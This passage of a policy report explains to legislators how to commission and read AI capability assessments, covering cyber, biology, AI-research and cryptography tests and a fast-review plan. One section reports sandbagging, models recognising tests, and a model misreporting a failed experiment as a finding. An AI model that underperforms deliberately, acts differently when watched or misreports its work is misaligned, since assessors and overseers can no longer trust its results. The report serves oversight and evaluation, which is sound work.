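| Internal records, such as test results, logs of staff use and the model's written reasoning | How hard the developer tested, and how much AI is speeding up its research | Anything the developer never recorded |
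| The weights | What a thief could do with a stolen copy, including after retraining it | Who would want to use it, and for what |

Developers sometimes offer two of these levels to different people. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that in November 2026 Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.2, the same model without the safeguards, to vetted groups. An assessor with both versions could test the safeguards and the underlying model separately.

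METR's work on Opus 5.5 shows that the access an assessor needs depends on the claim. METR considered whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests through a programming interface can help answer the first question. Answering the second requires examining the company's records, which METR did in its longer study inside Anthropic that autumn.

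Few assessors should want to hold the weights themselves, because they would then have to protect them from theft. They can usually run their tests on the developer's computers. Access is not in dispute for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, since anyone can download the weights, retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

### Sixty failures and one success

A model's success on a task shows that it has the claimed capability only if somebody checks how it succeeded. The answer might have been in its training data, or the model might have exploited a mistake in the test. The checker should repeat the task on a fresh example and confirm that the result works.

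Failures only limit how often the model succeeds. Suppose assessors ask a model to complete an attack 60 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is 4.9 per cent, or about one in twenty. An attacker with a 5 per cent success rate who can try 100 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Getting the limit down to one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

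The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers used the model as well as an attacker would. Testers who try sixty times with the same clumsy instructions learn very little about what better instructions would achieve. The effort to get a model's best performance is called "elicitation", and it includes better instructions, software tools, further training and more computing time. A committee should expect a test report to describe that effort in some detail.

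Uplift trials have a different weakness, which is size. Suppose 10 per cent of people can complete a task using the internet, and a committee wants to know whether a model raises that to 20 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the model makes no difference, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling. Those choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

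people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The trial therefore needs about 200 people with the model and 200 without. With 125 in each group, the chance of detecting the doubling drops to about 60 per cent, and with 50 it is under 30 per cent. A small trial that finds "no statistically significant uplift" may have had little chance of detecting any, and a press release is unlikely to mention this.

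### Cyberattacks: the Mythos claims

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. It described Mythos as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" and gave it first to selected companies, so they could repair their software before similar models spread. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

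Sceptics suspected a sales pitch, and some doubted that Mythos was special. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, took pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave them to small models that anyone can download. All eight models it tried spotted the flaw in the extract from the FreeBSD operating system. The check is useful, but AISLE had already done the hard part by choosing the extract, whereas Mythos had to search the whole program. A fair comparison would also have to include sound code, because a model that reports a flaw in every extract would pass a test made only of flawed ones.

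Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. AISI published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

In each of the institute's short exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, apparently the same one it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

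Mythos failed on another simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office computers it had to get through to reach that equipment, so AISI learned little about how well Mythos could attack the equipment.

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to a network. As in the Kimi test, the simulated networks had no defenders, so the testers could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, took this to mean that Anthropic's claims were still unsettled. That is fair for a bank with a good security team, but the result was bad news for the many hospitals and town councils that don't have one.

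The tests used simulated networks, so they also couldn't confirm Anthropic's claim of thousands of flaws in real software. The best evidence for that claim comes from the people who maintain the software, because each flaw they confirm and repair is a success verified without relying on Anthropic's word.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence that the newer version is better, because with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result matters more, since three verified successes show that a model can complete the simulation. If a minister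 had told Parliament in April that AI models could not complete it, that statement would have been out of date by mid-May.

The scores also depended on spending. Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and customers pay by the token. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, found that Mythos kept improving up to that limit, and expected it to improve further with more. Willison (2026), a software developer, highlighted a colleague's remark that security was becoming a spending contest between attackers and defenders. AISI therefore measured what Mythos could do on a stated budget, which a foreign intelligence service could exceed.

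Restricting a model also delays wider access to similar capabilities for only a limited time. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models performed as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Kimi K3's average on the simulated company network in July was close to Opus 4.6's in April, though only Kimi K3 finished the attack, and it did so once.

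### Biology: written answers and laboratory work

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, so researchers use substitute tests. The cheapest is a written exam. One such exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent.

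Uplift trials test whether people can use the knowledge a model shows in exams. In a trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic reported in May 2025, small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts gave plans written with Opus 4 an average score of 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for plans written with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. Nearly 90 per cent of those with models said the safeguards gave them little trouble.

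The same month, the non-profit Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory study of the same question. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants tried harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

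The conclusion a legislator should draw from this result depends on the question. On a rough calculation, the data rule out an increase of more than about seven percentage points. If a committee had set a threshold of ten points, as in the sample charge about biosecurity, the trial would have been evidence against the claim. But so few people finished that the models could still have nearly tripled the success rate. A committee that wanted to know whether AI could double the number of capable novices would therefore have learned almost nothing.

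There were hints of a smaller effect. People with access to models did better on four of the five individual tasks. 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Active Site estimated from the pooled results that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

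Defenders of written tests can argue that laboratory trials are too slow. Active Site tested models from mid-2025 and reported the results eight months later, and developers have since replaced those models several times. The trial therefore doesn't show what Fable 5.2 can do. A developer can run a written test on every new model in a day, and if a model fails questions that any competent biologist can answer, that is fairly good evidence that it won't be much help in the laboratory.

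Critics reply that passing proves much less than failing does. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, so correct written instructions are not enough on their own. The two February studies support the critics, since the large gains on computer tasks did not carry over to finished laboratory work. But the studies used different people, tasks and models, so their results can't be compared exactly.

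Results also depend on how well participants use the models. In the study of computer-based tasks, models working alone often beat novices working with models, which suggests that the novices used them poorly. People who use AI every day may get more out of it than the 2025 volunteers did. A sensible policy would use the quick written tests to decide which models warrant an expensive trial, and the trial to decide whether the danger is real. Any estimate of public risk would still need to include how many people might try to cause harm.

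### AI research: one test says ahead, another says not ready

Two tests from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether AI can do AI research. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as human experts at designing experiments. In November, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

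TasteVal has eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate AI system writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to work under the same limits with the same coding system and no AI help with their ideas. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for judging the model. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model counts as twice as efficient.

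The figure of 2.3 has a wide confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied so much from problem to problem. It also describes speed more than quality. Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every fifteen months. Both trends come from the same attempts. The last part of an expert's improvement usually takes many hours, so a model that ends up slightly better can pass the expert's final score much sooner. An advocate on either side could quote one trend and leave out the other.

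TasteVal was also easier for the models than real research would be, because they could check their progress at any time against a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could have been due to chance. The experts didn't attempt this harder version, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better.

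*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test that is closer to a job. In the first round, in October, six models attempted tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results against the points it would check in an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 per cent. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65. Hong and colleagues explain that 65 per cent is still a failed task, because someone has to find and correct the mistakes. The models may also have picked up the easier points first, so the score doesn't mean that two-thirds of the job is done.

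A single score can hide errors like one from October, when GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. TasteVal describes a related weakness in Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check how much the results varied by chance. The strongest human experts measured this variation and ignored any improvement smaller than it.

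The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. TasteVal gave the models a well-defined problem, a reliable score and an assistant to do the coding, then measured how quickly they improved. Epoch gave them less guidance and assessed whether the finished work was good enough to use. A model that is excellent at improving a score can easily be poor at judging whether that score is meaningful.

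Other tests mostly gave similar results. Anthropic tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, a part of research judgement that TasteVal leaves out. Its Fable 5 model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 77 per cent for another human researcher. Because the test used only 92 pairs, the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Epoch AI asked models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's improvement.

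Inventiveness may matter less in routine research than that suggests. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a new idea at its core, and none among the human experts' submissions either. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reasonably argues that success on narrow, easily checked tasks is weak evidence of how well models would do at research where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

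None of these tests measures how much faster a developer is improving its models because of AI, which is probably what a legislator most wants to know. METR studied this at Anthropic using internal records. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". This is consistent with Epoch's results, because staff can work much faster with a tool that fails every task by an employee's standard, as long as they catch its errors. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes much the same division of labour, with AI systems running experiments while people set priorities and judge the results.

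### When a model performs differently under test

All these results depend on a model doing its best in a test and behaving the same way afterwards. A model may not do its best for mundane reasons, such as refusing a task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn left that problem out of those models' results, but a careless tester would have recorded a zero and reported that the models lacked the skill.

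A more serious problem is that the model may notice signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an oddly convenient password, and respond differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar with much simpler software. They recognised the routine of an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it ended, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model could behave well in tests because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests, even if nobody at the developer intended this.

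Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could make a dangerous model look weak. In 2025, researchers at AISI and elsewhere tested whether testers could detect it, as described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained some models to do badly on purpose, and another tried to distinguish them from models that were simply less capable, but could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the honest models, so a sudden improvement did not prove concealment.

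Assessors can make this kind of error less likely. They can check whether the model fails easy questions on a dangerous subject but answers harder ones on a related harmless subject. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although these won't always appear. Other checks are to compare test results with logs of ordinary use and to retrain the model to see whether its scores jump. Most of these checks require more access than a customer account provides, so a reassuring result from the public product alone should count for less than the same result from an assessor who saw the logs and could retrain the model.

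### A checklist for reading a test report

Committee staff can go through these questions without technical training. If the report doesn't answer one, they should ask the assessor in writing.

| Ask | Be careful if |
|---|---|
| Which model and version did the assessor test, and when? | The developer has since released a newer version |
| What exactly was the claim? | The test covers a neighbouring question, such as exam answers in place of laboratory work |
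| What access did the assessor have? | The report says the model "cannot" do something, but the assessor only had the product with its safeguards on |
| How hard did they try to get the best performance? | The report gives no budget, tools or number of attempts, or scores were still rising when the money ran out |
| If the model succeeded, who checked? | Only another AI model did, or the answer was already online |
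| If it failed, how many times? | Three divided by the number of attempts is still a worrying success rate |
| If people took part, how many, and who were they? | The groups were too small to detect the effect the committee cares about, or the users were unlike the people it worries about |
| What was the comparison? | The report compares the model with nothing, or with experts working under unusual limits |
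| How wide is the confidence interval? | The press release gives a single number |
| What did the test leave out compared with real life? | There were no defenders, no alarms, or a perfect score to aim at |
| Did the assessor look for refusals, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test? | The report treats every refusal as a failure |
| What did the developer remove or refuse? | The main conclusion rests on evidence that nobody outside can see |
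| What result would have changed the assessor's mind? | The assessor chose the threshold after seeing the scores |

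## Getting an answer in days or weeks

A committee can put every question on that checklist to an assessor and still get the answers after the vote. The table compares how long assessors have taken to produce something an outsider could use. It counts from the request or, where nobody made one, from the day the assessors could first see the evidence. Alongside familiar bodies, it covers four others:

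- the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, which judged mathematical results from Anthropic in November 2026
- the National Academies' letters during the COVID-19 pandemic
- the commission on missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998
- the working group behind California's report on frontier AI

| Assessment | Total time | Time on the study itself |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI on Kimi K3 | 1 week from the model's release | A week at most |
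| National Academies' COVID-19 letters | Days to a few weeks | Much the same |
| CIRG on Anthropic's results | 2 weeks | 2 weeks at most |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | At least 11 weeks | 11 weeks |
| California's working group | 8½ months | 5½ months to a public draft |
| A full OTA assessment | 1 to 2 years | Most of it |
| Rumsfeld Commission | 22 months | 6 months |
| JASON on plutonium, 2024–2026 | 2 years, plus 4 months before the public could read it | Part of 2025 |
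| National Academies on the polygraph | 3 years | 19 months |

In several of the slow cases, much of the delay occurred outside the study itself. The polygraph review took 36 months, but 13 of those passed before anyone signed a contract, and about four more before the committee started work. Congress created the Rumsfeld Commission in September 1996, but its nine members didn't meet until January 1998, so assembling the commission took more than twice as long as its work.

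Background checks for a top-secret clearance can add months, a delay JASON avoids because its members are already cleared. A company can add a year by refusing access, as Backpage did with the Senate. Outside review takes days if the reviewers are already waiting for the draft, and far longer if they still have to be found. The sponsor can then withhold the result, as NNSA did for more than four months with JASON's 2019 letter.

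CAISI and the British institute assessed Kimi K3 quickly because they already employed the testers and had tests they had run on other models, and because Moonshot was offering Kimi to the public.

### Two weeks to judge an attack on encryption

The closest example of a fast outside review comes from cryptography. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, if one is built, so NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. In hundreds of dimensions, it is very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given spot. In 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems, along with results that support the security of others.

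Anthropic showed the results to "several" members of CIRG on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The panel published its verdict the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The members who saw the results first had 14 days to assess them, and the others may have had fewer.

It is less clear who set up the panel, because CIRG's website named no founder or funder at launch. It listed 21 cryptographers, mostly from universities, who served in a personal capacity and may well have been unpaid. The public learned of the group from a post by Steve Weis, who works at Anthropic. Weis then said it was "not an Anthropic group" (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The website had no information on how the group would choose what to review, how it would publish or whether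 it had any formal authority.

Anthropic controlled access, and a legislator would have had to ask whether the panelists were paid and how they were chosen. She might also have wanted to know that one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He is among the people best able to judge an attack on these algorithms, but he also has more reason than most to hope it fails. The panel could have printed this connection beside his name, though it is no reason to exclude him.

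CIRG had to work out what a theorem meant for software that people already use. The cost of the new attack grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected as the lattices get bigger. If *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, and the number of blocks stays the same, the number of steps is roughly:

*n*^(*c* × log *n*)

The theorem does not give a value for *c*, so nobody could tell from a correct proof whether the standards were safe. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use *n* = 256, whose base-2 logarithm is 8. To take two invented values, if *c* were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ steps, or 2⁶⁴, which would be alarming. If *c* were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. With help from AI models, the panel estimated how many operations the attack would need against the smallest versions of both standards, and found that even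 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short. It also noted that the standards are made stronger by adding blocks, whereas the attack's advantage appears as the blocks get larger.

CIRG therefore advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. This is a good example of a quick answer because it separates the current position from what might change.

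Part of the statement relied on Anthropic's claim that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems. CIRG attributed this claim to the company, but Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, presented it as the panel's own. The difference matters because outsiders did not know how hard Anthropic had searched. CIRG asked AI developers to report in future what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

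Once the papers were public, anyone could examine them. A day later, Ryan (2026) explained them for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also said by 2 December that the papers did not threaten post-quantum cryptography.

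Some verdicts take longer to reach than they appear to. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement. But the newsletter qtonicquantum pointed out in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* that Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, which gave them weeks to check it.

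### The findings that outsiders could not check

On 2 December, two days after CIRG's reassuring statement about lattices, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries that affected some cryptography "currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). CIRG had been right about the papers it reviewed, but a legislator who relied on its statement to judge whether AI had broken encryption would have been out of date two days later.

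In its own statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST named no affected algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures. NIST answered in three days, but a hurried aide could easily have read its confidence as covering the privately disclosed findings too.

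The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, went further the same day. He confirmed that the unpublished discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's papers. He would not name them or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery through classified American channels. His confirmation is therefore a second opinion only if British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves, and a member of Parliament would need to ask him whether they did.

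On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the public waited for the first warning. Both companies brought forward the move of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which will cost them money and is perhaps the best evidence that they take the problem seriously.

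Outsiders had to guess at the rest. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of codes, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Soghoian reports that the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the older RSA system was affected too, while a former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the announcements. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

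The secrecy is easier to defend here than it was for CAISI's test scores, because a rival who knew which algorithm was weak would know where to point its own AI models. But officials could have let a few outside cryptographers read the proofs and confirm, under their own names, that the weakness was real and the official advice adequate. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had halted the companies' cryptography research and wanted a "first look" at any later findings, as well as security clearances for those involved. Under such rules, a panel like CIRG probably couldn't see results two weeks early unless its members already held clearances.

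### Why a proof is quicker to check than a danger

Readers with the right training can check each step of a proof without asking the developer for anything, and a computer can do it for them. Anthropic published its lattice proofs in Lean, a language that lets software confirm that each step follows from the last. Some results are even easier to check. If a developer says that its model has found the factors of 8,633, a schoolchild can confirm the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. It doesn't matter how the model found the factors or how many times it failed first.

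The consequences take longer to assess. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, writes that a verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications people attach to it. CIRG's cost estimate addressed one of those implications. The danger to the public also depends on who else could find the same weakness and how many old systems remain in use. An official who says there is no immediate threat is therefore judging what foreign intelligence services can do, as well as the mathematics.

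Assessors cannot quickly check any part of a claim about what a model enables people to do, because that requires a trial with volunteers. The laboratory work in Active Site's trial took eight weeks, and hiring twice as many supervisors would not have cut that to four. Unlike a correct proof, the result can also be out of date by the time it appears.

Cyberattacks fall in between. A computer can detect within seconds whether a model has broken into a test network, so a success is almost as easy to check as a pair of factors, but ruling out that a model could break in takes much longer.

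### Letters during a pandemic

In early March 2020 the National Academies set up a standing committee to answer urgent questions from the White House science office and the US health department about COVID-19. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Academies' medical branch, chaired it. A few experts drafted each answer as a short letter, called a rapid expert consultation, and outside reviewers read it before release. Because the committee already existed, nobody had to negotiate a contract or appoint a panel for each question.

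The letters were careful, and later evidence has supported the important ones. On 1 April the committee told the White House that the available research, though limited, supported the possibility that the virus spread through ordinary breathing as well as coughs and sneezes. Six days later it warned against assuming that warm weather would slow the epidemic.

Its letter on home-made fabric masks shows the limits of the method. The letter is dated 8 April, five days after federal health officials recommended such masks. Laboratory tests suggested that fabric could stop larger droplets, but there was little evidence about the smallest particles or how people would use masks in daily life. A better answer required a trial. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, published by Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues in late 2021, reported one with about 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Promoting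 surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11 per cent, while the effect of cloth masks was too small to distinguish from chance.

The fabric tests were quick and relevant, but they measured the material, not how people would use it. A written virology exam for a model has the same limitation. The committee also had published research to summarise. Hardly any exists for a model released last week, so a letter about such a model would mostly assess what its developer had chosen to report.

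### The Rumsfeld Commission's six months

In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that for the next 15 years no country other than the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the mainland United States. Republicans in Congress did not believe it, and the next year they passed a law creating a commission to reassess the threat. The director of the CIA appointed the nine members after consulting congressional leaders. Six were Republican choices and three were Democratic ones. The members included two retired generals and Richard Garwin, a physicist and well-known critic of missile defence. They had access to highly classified intelligence, and the law gave them six months from their first meeting to report.

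The commissioners met their deadline and agreed unanimously. On 15 July 1998 they reported that North Korea and Iran could each build a missile able to strike the United States within about five years of deciding to, that Iraq could do so within ten, and that the United States might have little or no warning. On 31 August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American analysts, and the launch made the commission's warning look prescient.

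Later events fit the commission's forecast less well. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, and Iran had still not tested one 25 years after the report. The commission's defenders can correctly answer that its five years began only when a country decided to build the missile, but that condition makes the forecast almost impossible to refute. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, argued in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (2003) that the commission had shifted attention from what was likely to what was possible, and that the intelligence agencies then did the same. Garwin objected when politicians used the report to argue for missile defence, which the commission had not assessed.

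A legislature seeking an assessment of AI could copy how the commission was staffed, but should word the question differently. The commission's members came from both sides, could see the secret evidence, and gave Congress a unanimous answer in six months. But a group asked what a model *could* do under the worst assumptions will usually find something alarming. The legislature should also ask how likely that outcome is, and by what date the assessors would admit they were wrong if it hasn't happened. The deadline should run from the day the law passes, because the commission's six months of work began only after a wait of nearly 16 months.

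### California's year from veto to law

Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. The same day he announced that three academics would help California find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took public comments for three weeks and finished the report on 17 June. Senator Scott Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to reflect some of its recommendations, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto.

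The draft mattered as much as the final report, because legislators could use it three months earlier, while critics could still correct it. The final report noted that evidence of AI's contribution to risks from biological and similar weapons had grown since March.

The group tested no models. It was advising on what kind of law to write, and published evidence and the history of other industries were mostly enough for that. It would have been the wrong body to ask whether a particular model could help someone grow a virus. The governor, not the legislature, had also chosen the group. Legislators were entitled to consider that Li ran an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had opposed SB 1047.

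### Three speeds

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help, and a committee has to vote on an emergency bill in six weeks. No single assessment would be both fast and thorough enough, so the committee could order three at once, each with its own deadline.

| | First view | Tested finding | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 5 working days | 30 days | 6 months |
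| Assessors | Three experts on retainer | A testing institute or private evaluator, with two outside reviewers | A balanced committee with its own researchers |
| Evidence | The developer's report, earlier tests, a call with its engineers | The assessor's own tests, with and without safeguards | Trials with people, internal records, classified intelligence |
| Can say | Whether the claim is plausible and what is missing | What the model did under stated conditions | How much the model helps people, and how widely the result applies |
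| Should not be trusted to say | That the model is safe, or cannot do the task | How much it would help real criminals | What newer models can do |

The first view is mainly useful for stopping a bad decision. The experts might find that the developer tested the model on a network with no defenders, as CAISI and the British institute did with Kimi, and tell the committee not to assume that the model could break into a well-protected hospital. They should give a rough probability, since legislators could not tell what OTA meant by "significant", and list what they took on trust. "We cannot tell yet" has to be an acceptable answer. The experts' names should be at the top, because commentators treated Carter's paper on missile defence as the view of Congress's own experts. The view should lapse after 60 days unless someone renews it.

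A tested finding fits into 30 days only if several jobs overlap:

- Days 1–3: the committee and the assessor fill in the charge.
- Days 4–7: the developer provides the model, and the assessor checks that the tests work on it.
- Days 8–21: the assessor runs the tests. This gives it ten working days, as many as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.
- Days 22–26: the reviewers and the developer read the draft at the same time.
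- Days 27–30: the assessor makes corrections and sends the report to the committee.

Attempts can run at the same time, so money limits their number more than time does. By the rule of three, showing that a model succeeds in fewer than one in a hundred attempts takes about 300 attempts with no successes. If each attempt used the British institute's full limit of 100 million tokens, at an assumed price of $5 per million, the 300 attempts would cost $150,000.

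The full study would reach the committee long after the vote, which is a reason to give the emergency bill an expiry date. Six months is tight for a trial with human participants. Two weeks to agree on the terms of reference, six for recruitment and ethical approval, eight for the trial, four for analysis and four for review add up to 24 weeks, which leaves two to spare. Active Site took about eight months from its trial in the summer of 2025 to publication. If the study runs late, the team should publish a draft on time, as California's working group did, and mark what is unfinished.

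The base rate, here the number of people who will try to attack hospitals, remains a separate question for intelligence agencies and the police.

### What to arrange in advance

The committee can realistically meet these deadlines only if it has already recruited its assessors. Thirty experts in computer security, biology, cryptography and AI research would probably cover most claims. Guaranteeing each of them ten days' work a year at $2,000 a day would cost $600,000 a year. They should declare their shareholdings, grants and friendships in the industry when they join, so that staff need only an afternoon to pick three without obvious conflicts. Both parties should approve the list, which should be public from the start. Knodel notes that when CIRG's website appeared amid rumours about broken encryption, people took the panel's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

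About a third of the experts should hold security clearances. In the United States the executive branch carries out the background checks, so a committee should request them well before it has a dispute with the president. A master contract, like the one that let agencies order JASON studies, would spare the committee a new negotiation for each question.

Developers should agree to standing terms of access before there is anything embarrassing to find. A workable agreement would include these:

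- The assessor gets the named version of the model, with and without safeguards, within three working days.
- The developer answers written questions within two working days.
- It may ask the assessor to remove specific secrets, but not findings, and the report lists what it removed.
- The assessor may say at any time what the developer has refused.

A developer could still back out of a voluntary agreement, but only by publicly breaking its promise. If a law already requires access, the same terms could go into the regulations.

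The committee also needs a template charge with blanks for the model, the task, the user, the comparison and the threshold. Members should expect to argue about the threshold on the first day. Testers should keep older models' scores on the same tasks, as UK AISI had done before it tested Mythos.

A yearly rehearsal would show whether these arrangements work. Staff could give the experts an old claim, such as Anthropic's first announcement of Mythos, with some of the evidence missing, and compare their five-day answer with what testers and software maintainers later found. Staff would also learn which developers respond when contacted.

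## Acting on the answer

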